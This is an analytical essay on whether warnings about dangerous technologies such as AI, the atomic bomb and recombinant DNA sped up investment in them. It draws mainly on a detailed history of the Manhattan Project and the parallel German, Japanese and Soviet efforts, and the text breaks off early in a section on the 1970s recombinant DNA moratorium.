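# Did public warnings about transformative technologies accelerate investment in them?

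## How a warning could draw investment, and how to tell whether it did

Scientists, officials and company founders have warned that nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence could do grave harm. Many hoped to slow the technology or make it safer. But it is hard to explain why a technology is dangerous without also explaining that it is powerful and may soon work, which is what investors and defence ministries want to know. Some critics therefore suspect that warnings cause acceleration, meaning that a technology gets more money, people or state effort than it would have without the warning, or gets them earlier.

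In 2012 Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if war or an asteroid ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines could surpass people and decide to dispose of them. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. In May 2015 he raised the same fear with President Obama and suggested regulation, but nothing came of it. He went on to co-found OpenAI, a laboratory he meant as a counterweight to Google. The same worry therefore had different results depending on who heard it.

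### How a warning can speed a technology up

A warning has to make the danger believable, so it usually contains a feasibility signal, meaning news that someone can build the technology, perhaps soon. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011), which catalogues ways that true information can cause harm, describes a similar risk called an "idea hazard". A well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea of using fission for a bomb. A demonstration that the bomb works makes it even more likely that someone will copy it.

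Bostrom defines an attention hazard as the risk that comes from "the mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas", even when those ideas are already in the open literature. Someone who wants to do harm has more possible methods than time to explore them. If a country's experts talk constantly about defence against viruses, he can infer that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives. Trying to suppress the subject may draw more attention to it, because secrecy makes information look valuable. Bostrom's example is the memoir *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) adds that a public dispute over whether a journal should have printed a result also draws attention to the result.

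Bostrom's argument applies only loosely to investment. He mostly has an adversary in mind, whereas most investors want to make money or cure diseases. He also considers only true information, and an exaggerated warning might attract as much money as an accurate one. The search problem still applies, because investors and ministers have more options than they have time to examine and can overlook a valuable one for years, even when it is public. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Katja Grace (2022) uses this example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* to argue that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people assume. If she is right, attention is scarce enough for a warning to affect what gets funded.

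Rivalry is the motive to build a dangerous technology because someone worse might build it first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed this motive in September 2026, in answer to calls for slower AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Grace uses some small games to show that belief in danger can strengthen or weaken this motive, depending on the numbers.

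Two players each own ten units and each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does. But if building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own, whether one or both build, each player does best by copying the other. Building alone then has an expected return of −1 (a 50% chance of gaining ten and a 50% chance of losing ten, minus the cost of building), so abstaining is better if the other player abstains. If the other player builds, abstaining loses ten units for certain and building loses six on average, so building is better.

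The same payoffs determine what the players do at any other probability of disaster. Below 45%, both build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each copies the other. Above 90%, neither has a reason to build. Grace stresses that her figures are made up, and the thresholds mean nothing outside the game. But a warning can persuade a listener that the technology is more dangerous, which favors restraint. If it also persuades the listener that a rival is already building the technology, the listener may, in the middle range, decide to build as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this second reaction. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and being behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice.

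A warning can also lead people to work on the technology. Skilled people who believe the warning may want to make the technology safe, and the obvious place to do so is often a laboratory that builds it. Musk told Isaacson in 2023 that he needed to focus on making AI safe, and continued, "That's why I'm starting an AI company." *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum post on how fear of AI relates to AI progress, suggests that engineers who hear about doom may also join simply because they find the work technically attractive or inevitable.

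Warnings can also serve as free publicity. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to sell an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Serazio accepts that a person can sincerely fear AI and advertise it at the same time. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) gives a longer list of corporate benefits from talk of extinction, including easier hiring and regulation that spares ordinary products. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete for it, which encourages investment. These mechanisms are all plausible, but none of the three works measures how much investment they produced.

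### How a warning can slow it down

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, complains that warnings have the opposite effect. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that end-of-the-world messaging is "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. Nvidia sells AI chips, so Huang has a reason to dislike such messaging, but the effect he describes is familiar.

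Regulation is the most direct way for a warning to hold back a technology. Grace's list of valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s. Stigma can also hold back a technology, even without a treaty. Hardly any country pursues the genetic modification of human beings, although a country that did might gain an advantage, and China imprisoned the man who edited the genes of babies there. Warnings can also increase a developer's exposure to liability. A developer whom experts have publicly warned will struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and an insurer who reads the warning can raise the premium. Researchers may also restrain themselves, as biologists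 did in the 1970s when they organised a halt to some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Grace admits that she is partly guessing how valuable her examples are, and safety worries were probably not the only reason some of them were held back.

One warning can set off several of these reactions. A speech might draw one investor's attention to a technology, scare off another, and prompt a law five years later. The net effect on investment matters most, and it can be positive or negative.

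### Why a rise in investment proves little

The usual evidence that warnings accelerated investment is that investment rose after a warning. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars went into AI after the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in developing more powerful systems. But a third event may have produced both the warning and the investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider this case in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion while talk of extinction was spreading. They see no evidence that the talk caused the funding, and offer the simpler explanation that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT excited investors, and the rush to develop and deploy AI then alarmed people. Uuk is not a disinterested judge, because he works at the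 Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, but the explanation is still a good one. The warnings could still have added to the investment, and the paper does not try to estimate how much.

Even without a common cause, an observer can mistake a trend already under way for an effect of the warning. Suppose funding for a hypothetical technology doubles every year, and a famous scientist warns about it at the end of year 3. The table gives three possible funding histories, in millions of dollars.

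| Effect of the warning | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Years 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 560 |
| Speeds funding up | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Slows funding down | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 285 |

A naive estimate compares funding in the three years after the warning with the $70 million total for the three years before. In the top row, funding rises eightfold, by $490 million, but the warning caused none of the increase. In the middle row, the naive estimate of the warning's effect is $630 million, but the real effect is $140 million, the difference between $700 million and $560 million. The estimate is most misleading in the bottom row, where funding quadruples and seems to have accelerated, although the warning cut it to about half of what it would have been.

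The right comparison is with what would have happened without the warning (the counterfactual). Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study the effect of, for example, a smoking ban on hospital admissions. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial on the standard method, takes the counterfactual to be the earlier trend continued unchanged. This is much better than comparing before with after, but it is still a guess, since no technology's funding doubles forever. It also does not rule out a common cause. If a technical breakthrough in year 4 had raised funding to 100, 200 and 400, the figures would match the middle row exactly. *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, a study of hospital funding in Ireland, cautions that trend comparisons can overstate an effect when there is no control group. For AI or the atomic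 bomb, a control group would have to be a similar technology with a similar breakthrough but no warning, and it is not clear that one exists.

The choice of cases can also mislead, because people remember the atomic bomb but few remember a technology that drew dire warnings and then went nowhere. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study. If warnings had no effect, and a third of the technologies people warned about boomed for other reasons, a history that included only the booms would still show investment rising after every warning.

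### What can change, and who hears

The question "Did the warning accelerate the technology?" also combines several possible effects. The most obvious is a change in the total invested, as in the table. Another is a change in timing. If years 4 to 6 had brought $160 million, $320 million and $80 million instead of $80 million, $160 million and $320 million, the total would still be $560 million, but by the end of year 5 the field would have received twice as much as on the original schedule. Timing could matter more than the total for a weapon in wartime, or for safety research that needs time to catch up.

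A warning can also change who builds a technology without changing the amount invested or the schedule. Half of the $560 million might go to a new laboratory whose founders took the warning seriously. They might be more careful than the people they displaced, or just one more competitor. People arguing about OpenAI often switch between these possibilities. One reply to *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* allows that fear of AI may have helped create OpenAI but doubts that OpenAI's work was pivotal for the field's progress, and the two claims are compatible.

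A warning's effect also depends on its audience. A private warning to an official, such as the letter about atomic bombs that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, reaches someone who can order a programme. It creates no public stigma and gives campaigners nothing to use, so most of the ways a warning can slow a technology don't operate unless the official chooses to use them. It also tends to leave a short paper trail from letter to budget. A public warning reaches investors, voters, rivals and regulators together, so its effects are harder to trace. Lewis and colleagues advise people who hold hazardous biological information to disclose it in whatever way helps good actors most relative to bad ones, which sometimes means telling only a few people. That requires a good guess about what those few will do. A private warning to a powerful person may also do nothing,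 as Musk's meeting with Obama illustrates.

### Five questions for each case

Statistical methods can't settle cases this unusual, so we have to rely mostly on dates, documents and testimony. The same five questions apply to each case, and the 2012 conversation between Hassabis and Musk shows what we can and cannot learn from them.

1. **Who warned whom?** Hassabis had a company to fund and Musk had money. A regulator who heard the same words would have had different things to do about them.

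2. **What followed, and when?** Musk invested promptly. A short gap makes a connection more credible, because it leaves less time for other causes to intervene.

3. **What else was happening?** Similar warnings can land very differently. Fortune (2026) observes that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, there was no real public backlash against AI for his warning to join. By September 2026, when a departing Anthropic researcher's warning went viral, senators were taking up the subject.

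4. **What did the people who acted say moved them?** Musk's stated reason was to keep watch on DeepMind. That counts for something, but it comes from a biography published eleven years later, and people who own part of a company have cause to remember the purchase as a duty. Letters and minutes from the time are better evidence.

5. **Would it have happened anyway?** Google announced that it was buying DeepMind in January 2014. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, had dismissed Musk's fears, so it looks as though serious money was coming from a man whom the warning had left cold. But Musk had described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after his talk with Hassabis, and Isaacson's account leaves open whether Page would have taken an interest in the company without him.

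## The Einstein–Szilard letter and the race for an atomic bomb

Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt is credited with starting the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and that some people now propose as a model for AI. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who drafted most of the letter, had first tried to interest a government in atomic energy five years earlier, but received no funding.

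### Szilard's first attempt

In September 1933 Szilard, who had left Berlin that spring, read in a London newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of large-scale atomic energy as moonshine. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled realizing as he crossed a street that a large enough mass of an element could sustain a chain reaction if the element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus of an atom) whenever it absorbed one. The two neutrons would set off two more reactions, those would set off four, and so on. Szilard had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he had some idea that such a reaction might lead to bombs.

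The physicists Szilard told were unmoved. G. P. Thomson showed no enthusiasm, and Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though the Russians might pay for them. In spring 1934 Szilard applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Szilard was also seeking funding. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace 2014), he explains that a secret patent had to pass through military channels, where technical staff would examine it closely and might decide to fund a project. Szilard explained his ideas at the War Office's research department in Woolwich on 27 September 1935. Eleven days later the War Office's director of artillery, Coombes (1935), wrote that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as his department was concerned.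 The Admiralty kept it secret anyway, but nobody funded any research.

This decision was reasonable. Nobody had discovered fission, Szilard could not name an element that behaved as he needed, and his favourite candidate, beryllium, turned out to be useless. Wellerstein told Grace that people who took Szilard for a crank in 1934 may have been right. Szilard could describe a danger but had no evidence that the technology was feasible. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, unaware that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had just found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Five weeks later he telegraphed to cancel the withdrawal.

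### The campaign for silence

Fission released a great deal of energy, but a chain reaction also required it to release neutrons, and Szilard wanted to find out quickly whether it did. His wealthy friends asked how sure he was that the experiment would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University.

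Szilard had already begun asking other physicists to keep such results from the Germans. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was the most likely to find the same thing. Enrico Fermi, who was working on fission at Columbia, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and saw no need for secrecy, but agreed to go along with the majority. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb, records that leading American and British physicists accepted a voluntary ban. Joliot refused, apparently because one American letter had gone to a journal before everybody had joined. His group reported in March that fission released neutrons, and on 22 April published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is high enough to make a chain reaction look possible.

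Szilard was right that German physicists would read Joliot's paper. Plokhy reports in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that around this time Paul Harteck, a physicist in Hamburg, told the military authorities in Berlin that the new physics would probably yield an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and that the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage". On 29 April, a week after Joliot's paper, German scientists met under the Ministry of Education and founded the Uranium Club to coordinate their research. Joliot's paper was a routine scientific report that contained no warning, but it was enough to prompt German physicists who understood it to issue their own.

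American physicists went on publishing for another year. In spring 1940 Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors could send papers they were unsure about publishing, and the physicists cooperated so fully that work on uranium fission largely disappeared from American journals. Wellerstein considers this system of secrecy, which the Army later took over, Szilard's most important contribution.

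### What the letter produced

Physicists had approached the American government before the letter. Fermi had briefed Navy officials in March 1939, and they had asked him to keep them informed. In July Szilard asked a Navy adviser for money and learned that the Navy could hardly support research of this kind. By then he had calculated that uranium combined with graphite looked promising for a chain reaction, and had begun to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so Szilard and Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to ask for his help. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, persuaded Szilard that Einstein should write to Roosevelt.

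Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, raised both the feasibility of an atomic bomb and rivalry with Germany. He told Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future, but that a bomb was "much less certain". A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He did not ask for a programme to build a bomb. He asked only that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, look for a supply of ore and help speed up the experiments, largely by finding private donors.

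The outbreak of war in Europe kept Sachs from seeing President Roosevelt until 11 October. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), Sachs summarised the science in his own words. Roosevelt replied that the aim was to see that "the Nazis don't blow us up" and told his aide that this required action. This led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium, chaired by Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy.

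When the committee first met, on 21 October, the physicists wanted official approval to show to reluctant private funders and did not intend to ask for money. Five days earlier, Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. Its research director had told him that he was a gambling man, but that this meant gambling with the stockholders' money. Szilard recalled that cost came up at the Washington meeting by accident. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, explained at length that a new weapon takes two wars to prove itself and that morale wins wars. Wigner replied that in that case someone should perhaps cut the Army's budget, and Adamson then promised the physicists the money.

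By 20 February 1940 the Army and Navy had transferred $6,000, but the work had slowed. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Fermi turned to cosmic rays while he waited for graphite.

Szilard then tried a threat. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to set up a chain reaction with graphite and uranium, and asked the editor to hold it. On 7 March Einstein wrote to Sachs, for forwarding to Roosevelt, that the paper would appear unless someone stopped it. Szilard's biographer William Lanouette calls this blackmail. Briggs had reported the transfer of the $6,000 more than two weeks before Einstein wrote, so the dates do not support Tillman's claim, in *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*, that the government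 came up with the money after the threat. The threat may have sped up the committee's next meeting, in late April, but an admiral whom Columbia's physics chairman had approached was also pressing for one.

In June 1940 Briggs called together a technical group that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, and told them at the start that he would dissolve it at the end of the day. The group was discussing spending around half a million dollars. Briggs feared that if the money produced nothing, Congress might ask why the government had spent it on the advice of men who were foreigners or recent citizens. By Szilard's account, dissolving the group stopped the work for another six months. Also in June, Roosevelt put the Uranium Committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush's committee signed its first uranium contract in November, for $40,000.

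Two years after Einstein's warning reached the president, uranium was still a minor item in American military research. Smyth counts sixteen approved uranium projects by November 1941, costing about $300,000 in all. He compares this with the several million dollars that the same organisation had by then approved for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### What the British produced

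Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a much more alarming document in 1940. Natural uranium is mostly a heavy isotope that hinders a chain reaction, and less than 1% of it is the lighter isotope uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb made from separated uranium-235 would need only about a pound. The estimate was far too low, but it implied that a bomb that might have needed a ship to carry it could instead be much smaller, and that a factory could make it in wartime.

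Frisch and Peierls wrote in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that they had no information that anyone else had thought of such a bomb, but because the underlying physics was public, they thought Germany might well be working on one. They argued that no shelter would offer effective protection and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a British one, so Britain should start production as soon as possible even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. They added that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. They recognized that their warning could itself help Germany, since a mere rumour linking isotope separation to a bomb might start a German scientist thinking along the right lines, so they asked for strict secrecy and told very few people.

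According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to the physicist Mark Oliphant, who passed it to Henry Tizard, the head of a government committee on air warfare. Tizard asked G. P. Thomson, who had shown no interest in Szilard's chain reaction some six years earlier, to form a group to investigate. Since then, fission had been discovered, war had begun, and two competent theorists had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Any of these could have changed Thomson's mind, but fear of Germany was not enough by itself, since his group, known as the MAUD Committee, was still doubtful at first.

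The MAUD Committee (1941) said it began "with more skepticism than belief", but by the summer of 1941 its members had concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. They put the cost of a separation plant at about £5 million, expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943, and asked for the highest priority. They also argued that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. This argument relied on rivalry between nations in general, so it would have justified a programme even if they had known that Germany was not building a bomb.

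Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work, and its report of 11 July disappointed him. Days later, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, he and his deputy James Conant received a draft of the British report. Briggs had not shared the British findings with his own committee. Oliphant discovered this while visiting the United States that summer and set about convincing influential American scientists in person, including Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who took the case to Bush and Conant.

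Conant received the official British report on 3 October 1941. On 9 October Bush summarised the British views for Roosevelt and Vice President Wallace, and Roosevelt agreed to broaden and reorganise the programme and pay for it from a special source. On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences committee (1941) advised that fission bombs might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. Its members thought that $50–100 million would pay for separating enough uranium (*The Manhattan Project*). Bush moved the work from the Uranium Committee to a new group called S-1. On 18 December, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the S-1 Committee gave Lawrence $400,000 for a single method of separation. That was more than the government had approved for all uranium projects in the previous two years.

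Roosevelt had agreed to the expansion in October, and the Uranium Committee's members heard about the new organisation just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war does not explain the change of direction. But that grant came eleven days after the attack, and the war must have made the later sums much easier to approve.

### From $400 million to $2 billion

In the summer of 1942 Bush recommended an all-out effort, with the Army Corps of Engineers in charge of construction. In December he sent Roosevelt a full estimate that the project would cost $400 million and produce six bombs in the first half of 1945. He added that Germany might well be ahead. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December.

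The project cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's figure. *The Manhattan Project* elsewhere puts the sum itemised in his report at $500 million, which would make it four times. His forecast of the timing was more accurate, since the Army tested the first bomb in July 1945. Wellerstein told Grace that this was partly luck, because the builders did not follow the route Bush expected.

| Date | What the money was for | Amount |
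|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | Materials, following the Einstein letter | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | First contract under Bush's committee | $40,000 |
| By November 1941 | All sixteen approved projects | about $300,000 |
| December 1941 | One grant to Lawrence, after the British report | $400,000 |
| December 1942 | Bush's estimate for the whole programme | $400 million |
| By the end of the war | Actual cost | about $2 billion |

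The earlier estimates were worse. The MAUD Committee's £5 million was worth about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. In a longer essay on the Manhattan Project, Wellerstein calculates that the two main plants for enriching uranium took 52% of the final budget, or about $1 billion. The British had a different and smaller plant in mind, so the comparison is rough, but their estimate was probably too low by a factor of tens. The warning that moved the Americans therefore underestimated both the amount of uranium a bomb needed and the cost, which made the bomb look easier to build. Roosevelt might still have approved the project in October 1941 if someone had told him it would cost $2 billion, but he made the decision without that figure.

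No one outside a small circle had a chance to object. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the funding request before a congressional appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy. Wellerstein notes that Roosevelt approved the programme apparently without advice from any outside body, and thinks a more ordinary bureaucratic process could easily have delayed or prevented it.

### Would the bomb have come without the letter?

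Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that very little would have changed without the letter. Sachs had already told Roosevelt about fission. If the president had not created a uranium committee in 1939, Wellerstein expects that something similar would have appeared elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory and certainly once Bush's organisation existed. More importantly, the committee did not lead to the bomb. By early 1941 its work had convinced the people in charge of American research that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. A British report changed their minds, and the British would have had the same report to send if Einstein had never written. Wellerstein told Grace that this was speculative and that he put the point more strongly than most historians do, though he did not expect serious historians of the subject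 to find it very controversial.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History takes the opposite view. It mentions the British report but says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, because Roosevelt quickly set up the Uranium Committee and S-1 followed in 1941. Stoff (2011), in *The "Einstein Letter"*, also credits the letter with starting the steps that led to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) is more cautious, and calls Roosevelt's approval of uranium research "merely the first decision among many". The museum and Stoff both rely on the fact that the letter came before the bomb, which is also true in Wellerstein's account.

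The figures support Wellerstein, since spending stayed small for two years after Sachs's meeting with Roosevelt and rose steeply within months of the British report. Wellerstein's own figure for early American spending, about $15 million for 1939 to 1941, is much higher than Smyth's and hard to reconcile with it. But even $15 million would have funded the Manhattan Project for only six days at its 1944 rate of $2.5 million a day.

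The graphite research is a better argument for the letter than the ones its defenders usually make. The $6,000 bought graphite, which Fermi used to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. By May 1940 the Columbia group knew that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer than they had thought, so a graphite reactor would probably work. Smyth credits this result with helping those who wanted more money, and the $40,000 contract in November paid for the next stage of the research. Reactors later made plutonium, the other possible explosive for a bomb. So the letter may have sped up one of the two routes to a bomb by some months, but probably not by years, because someone determined could have got $2,000 for graphite from a friend with money.

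In his longer essay, Wellerstein stresses that the project only just produced its bombs by the summer of 1945, and that a delay of a few more months could easily have meant no nuclear weapons before the war ended. This is in some tension with his claim that the letter made little difference, because a small change in timing could have decided whether anyone used the bomb at all.

It is not clear that the letter saved time. It led to Briggs taking charge of uranium research, and he dismissed his most energetic advisers in 1940 and did not pass on the British findings in 1941. Wellerstein's expectation that the Navy would have stepped in is also open to doubt, because the Navy had twice declined to do more than listen in 1939. By autumn 1940, however, it was paying Harold Urey to study isotope separation, so official interest was growing through more than one channel. The letter probably had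 a small effect on the reactor work, and its effect on the date of the bomb is uncertain.

Wellerstein's argument weakens the case for Einstein's importance more than the idea that warnings accelerate technologies, because it shifts the credit to another warning, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Frisch and Peierls were also refugees who feared a German bomb, and without their memorandum it is hard to see the MAUD Committee reporting when and as it did. Their warning differed from Einstein's because it included calculations suggesting that a bomb was feasible. American officials had known about the danger since 1939. Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, advised that the country "must not risk" letting an enemy be first to put fission to military use, even though he thought such use unlikely within two years. Rivalry made the subject urgent, but Bush and Conant hesitated because they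 believed the bomb was too difficult to build. People they trusted then told them it was not, which ended their hesitation and led to the funding.

These warnings also differ from most later ones about other technologies because they went privately to officials who could order research, and most of them asked for a programme. Acceleration was therefore the intended result of most of these warnings, which makes the bomb poor evidence that people who try to slow a technology down will speed it up by accident. The clearest wartime attempt at restraint seems to have been ineffective rather than counterproductive. In 1945 Szilard, who by then feared an American bomb more than a German one, drafted a petition against using it on Japan, but neither President Truman nor his secretary of war saw the petition before Hiroshima.

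### The same warning in other countries

German officials heard much the same case as American officials, but earlier. The Uranium Club was at first a low priority, and the army drafted many of its physicists to prepare for the invasion of Poland. On 1 September 1939, after receiving several letters from scientists about the military uses of fission, the Army Ordnance Office took over the project and began releasing physicists from service. The Office held its first meeting on the project on 16 September, almost a month before Sachs saw Roosevelt. In the autumn of 1939, Germany's programme looked more likely than America's to produce a bomb.

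German physicists were also afraid of the Americans. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, wrote after the war that the German authorities had become interested in atomic research because of news that the American military was funding it. Plokhy notes that there was no such funding before the war. If Heisenberg remembered correctly, a false report about America helped to start the German programme, which then helped to justify the American one.

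In early 1942 German Army Ordnance reviewed the work and decided against a major effort. As Wellerstein tells it, the reviewers accepted that a bomb was technically possible, but thought it too expensive, too risky and too slow for a war they expected to win soon. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, reviewed the work again in June. According to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Heisenberg told the military delegation at the decisive meeting that he was sceptical, and the Germans gave up the idea. They continued with a small reactor programme. Heisenberg had been worrying about an American bomb since at least the previous autumn, so he had the same motive as Frisch and Peierls, but he could not tell Speer that Germany could build one in time.

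Bush recommended an all-out American effort that summer. In December he told Roosevelt that Germany might be ahead, although the Germans had dropped out of the race six months earlier. The fear was sincere and reasonable given what the Allies knew, but the German programme never came close to a weapon. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known this.

Japan is a useful comparison because hardly anyone there raised an alarm. Yoshio Nishina, its leading nuclear physicist, had better equipment than the Germans but did not petition the government. In the summer of 1940 he happened to share a train with an army general, Takeo Yasuda, and their conversation got Yasuda interested in fission. Yasuda commissioned a report, circulated it, and asked for a feasibility study in April 1941. The Japanese programme stayed small, but so did the American one until the British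 intervened. After Hahn published his discovery of fission, it seems likely that any country with good physicists would have started a modest research project, whether or not those physicists were frightened.

The Soviet Union received a warning by accident. On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* printed a front-page article by William Laurence, a science reporter who feared a Nazi bomb. He described American experiments with uranium-235 and reported that German scientists were under orders to drop everything else and work on it. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, mailed the article to his father Vladimir, an eminent mineralogist in the Soviet Union. The elder Vernadsky wrote to the Academy of Sciences and then to the deputy premier, and by the end of July the Academy had a Commission on the Uranium Problem. Plokhy dates the start of the Soviet project to this article. Among these cases,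 it is the only clear one in which a public warning prompted a rival to act. The Soviet effort produced little before the German invasion stopped the research in June 1941. Soviet experts had rejected a bomb design from two physicists in Kharkiv, and that April the commission's chairman had described atomic energy as a more or less distant aim.

The lack of news drew attention next. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked through American and British journals and found that papers on fission had disappeared. He inferred that their authors were now working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Breit's committee had suppressed publication so effectively that the gap was noticeable in the Soviet Union. This is a good example of Bostrom's point that secrecy can draw attention to the value of a secret.

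The dates make it hard to credit Flyorov with the Soviet bomb, just as they make it hard to credit Einstein with the American one. Soviet agents in London had reported the MAUD Committee's conclusions in the autumn of 1941, about half a year before Flyorov wrote. The government had both his letter and the espionage when it ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. The spies' reports were more specific than Flyorov's warning to Stalin that the Americans were probably hiding something. They said that British experts thought a bomb was practicable, roughly what it would cost and when it might be ready, which was the same information that had persuaded Bush. Flyorov's letter may have helped to persuade officials who distrusted their own intelligence reports. But the effort remained small until August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone that a bomb was feasible.

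## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the start of the biotechnology industry

In July 1974, biologists published a letter that warned about recombinant DNA and asked their colleagues to stop some of their research. The physicists who warned Roosevelt about the atomic bomb had not asked for research to stop, so the biologists' case is a better test of whether a warning can backfire. Less than two years after the letter, one of its signers co-founded Genentech, the company that made genetic engineering a business. When Genentech went public in October 1980, its share price rose from $35 to $88 within twenty minutes (Harris, *In Pursuit of Unicorns*, 2024).

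Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, for example by splicing a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies the foreign gene every time it divides. With further engineering, it can also make the protein the gene specifies, such as insulin.

### The experiment Berg's laboratory gave up

Scientists proposed a commercial use for recombinant DNA, and warned about genetic manipulation, before the technique existed. In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed using spliced genes to mass-produce human hormones. The same month, Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith at Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn the public about human genetic manipulation. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) follows what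 happened next to Janet Mertz, who heard about the Harvard warning in a course at MIT and joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford in December 1970.

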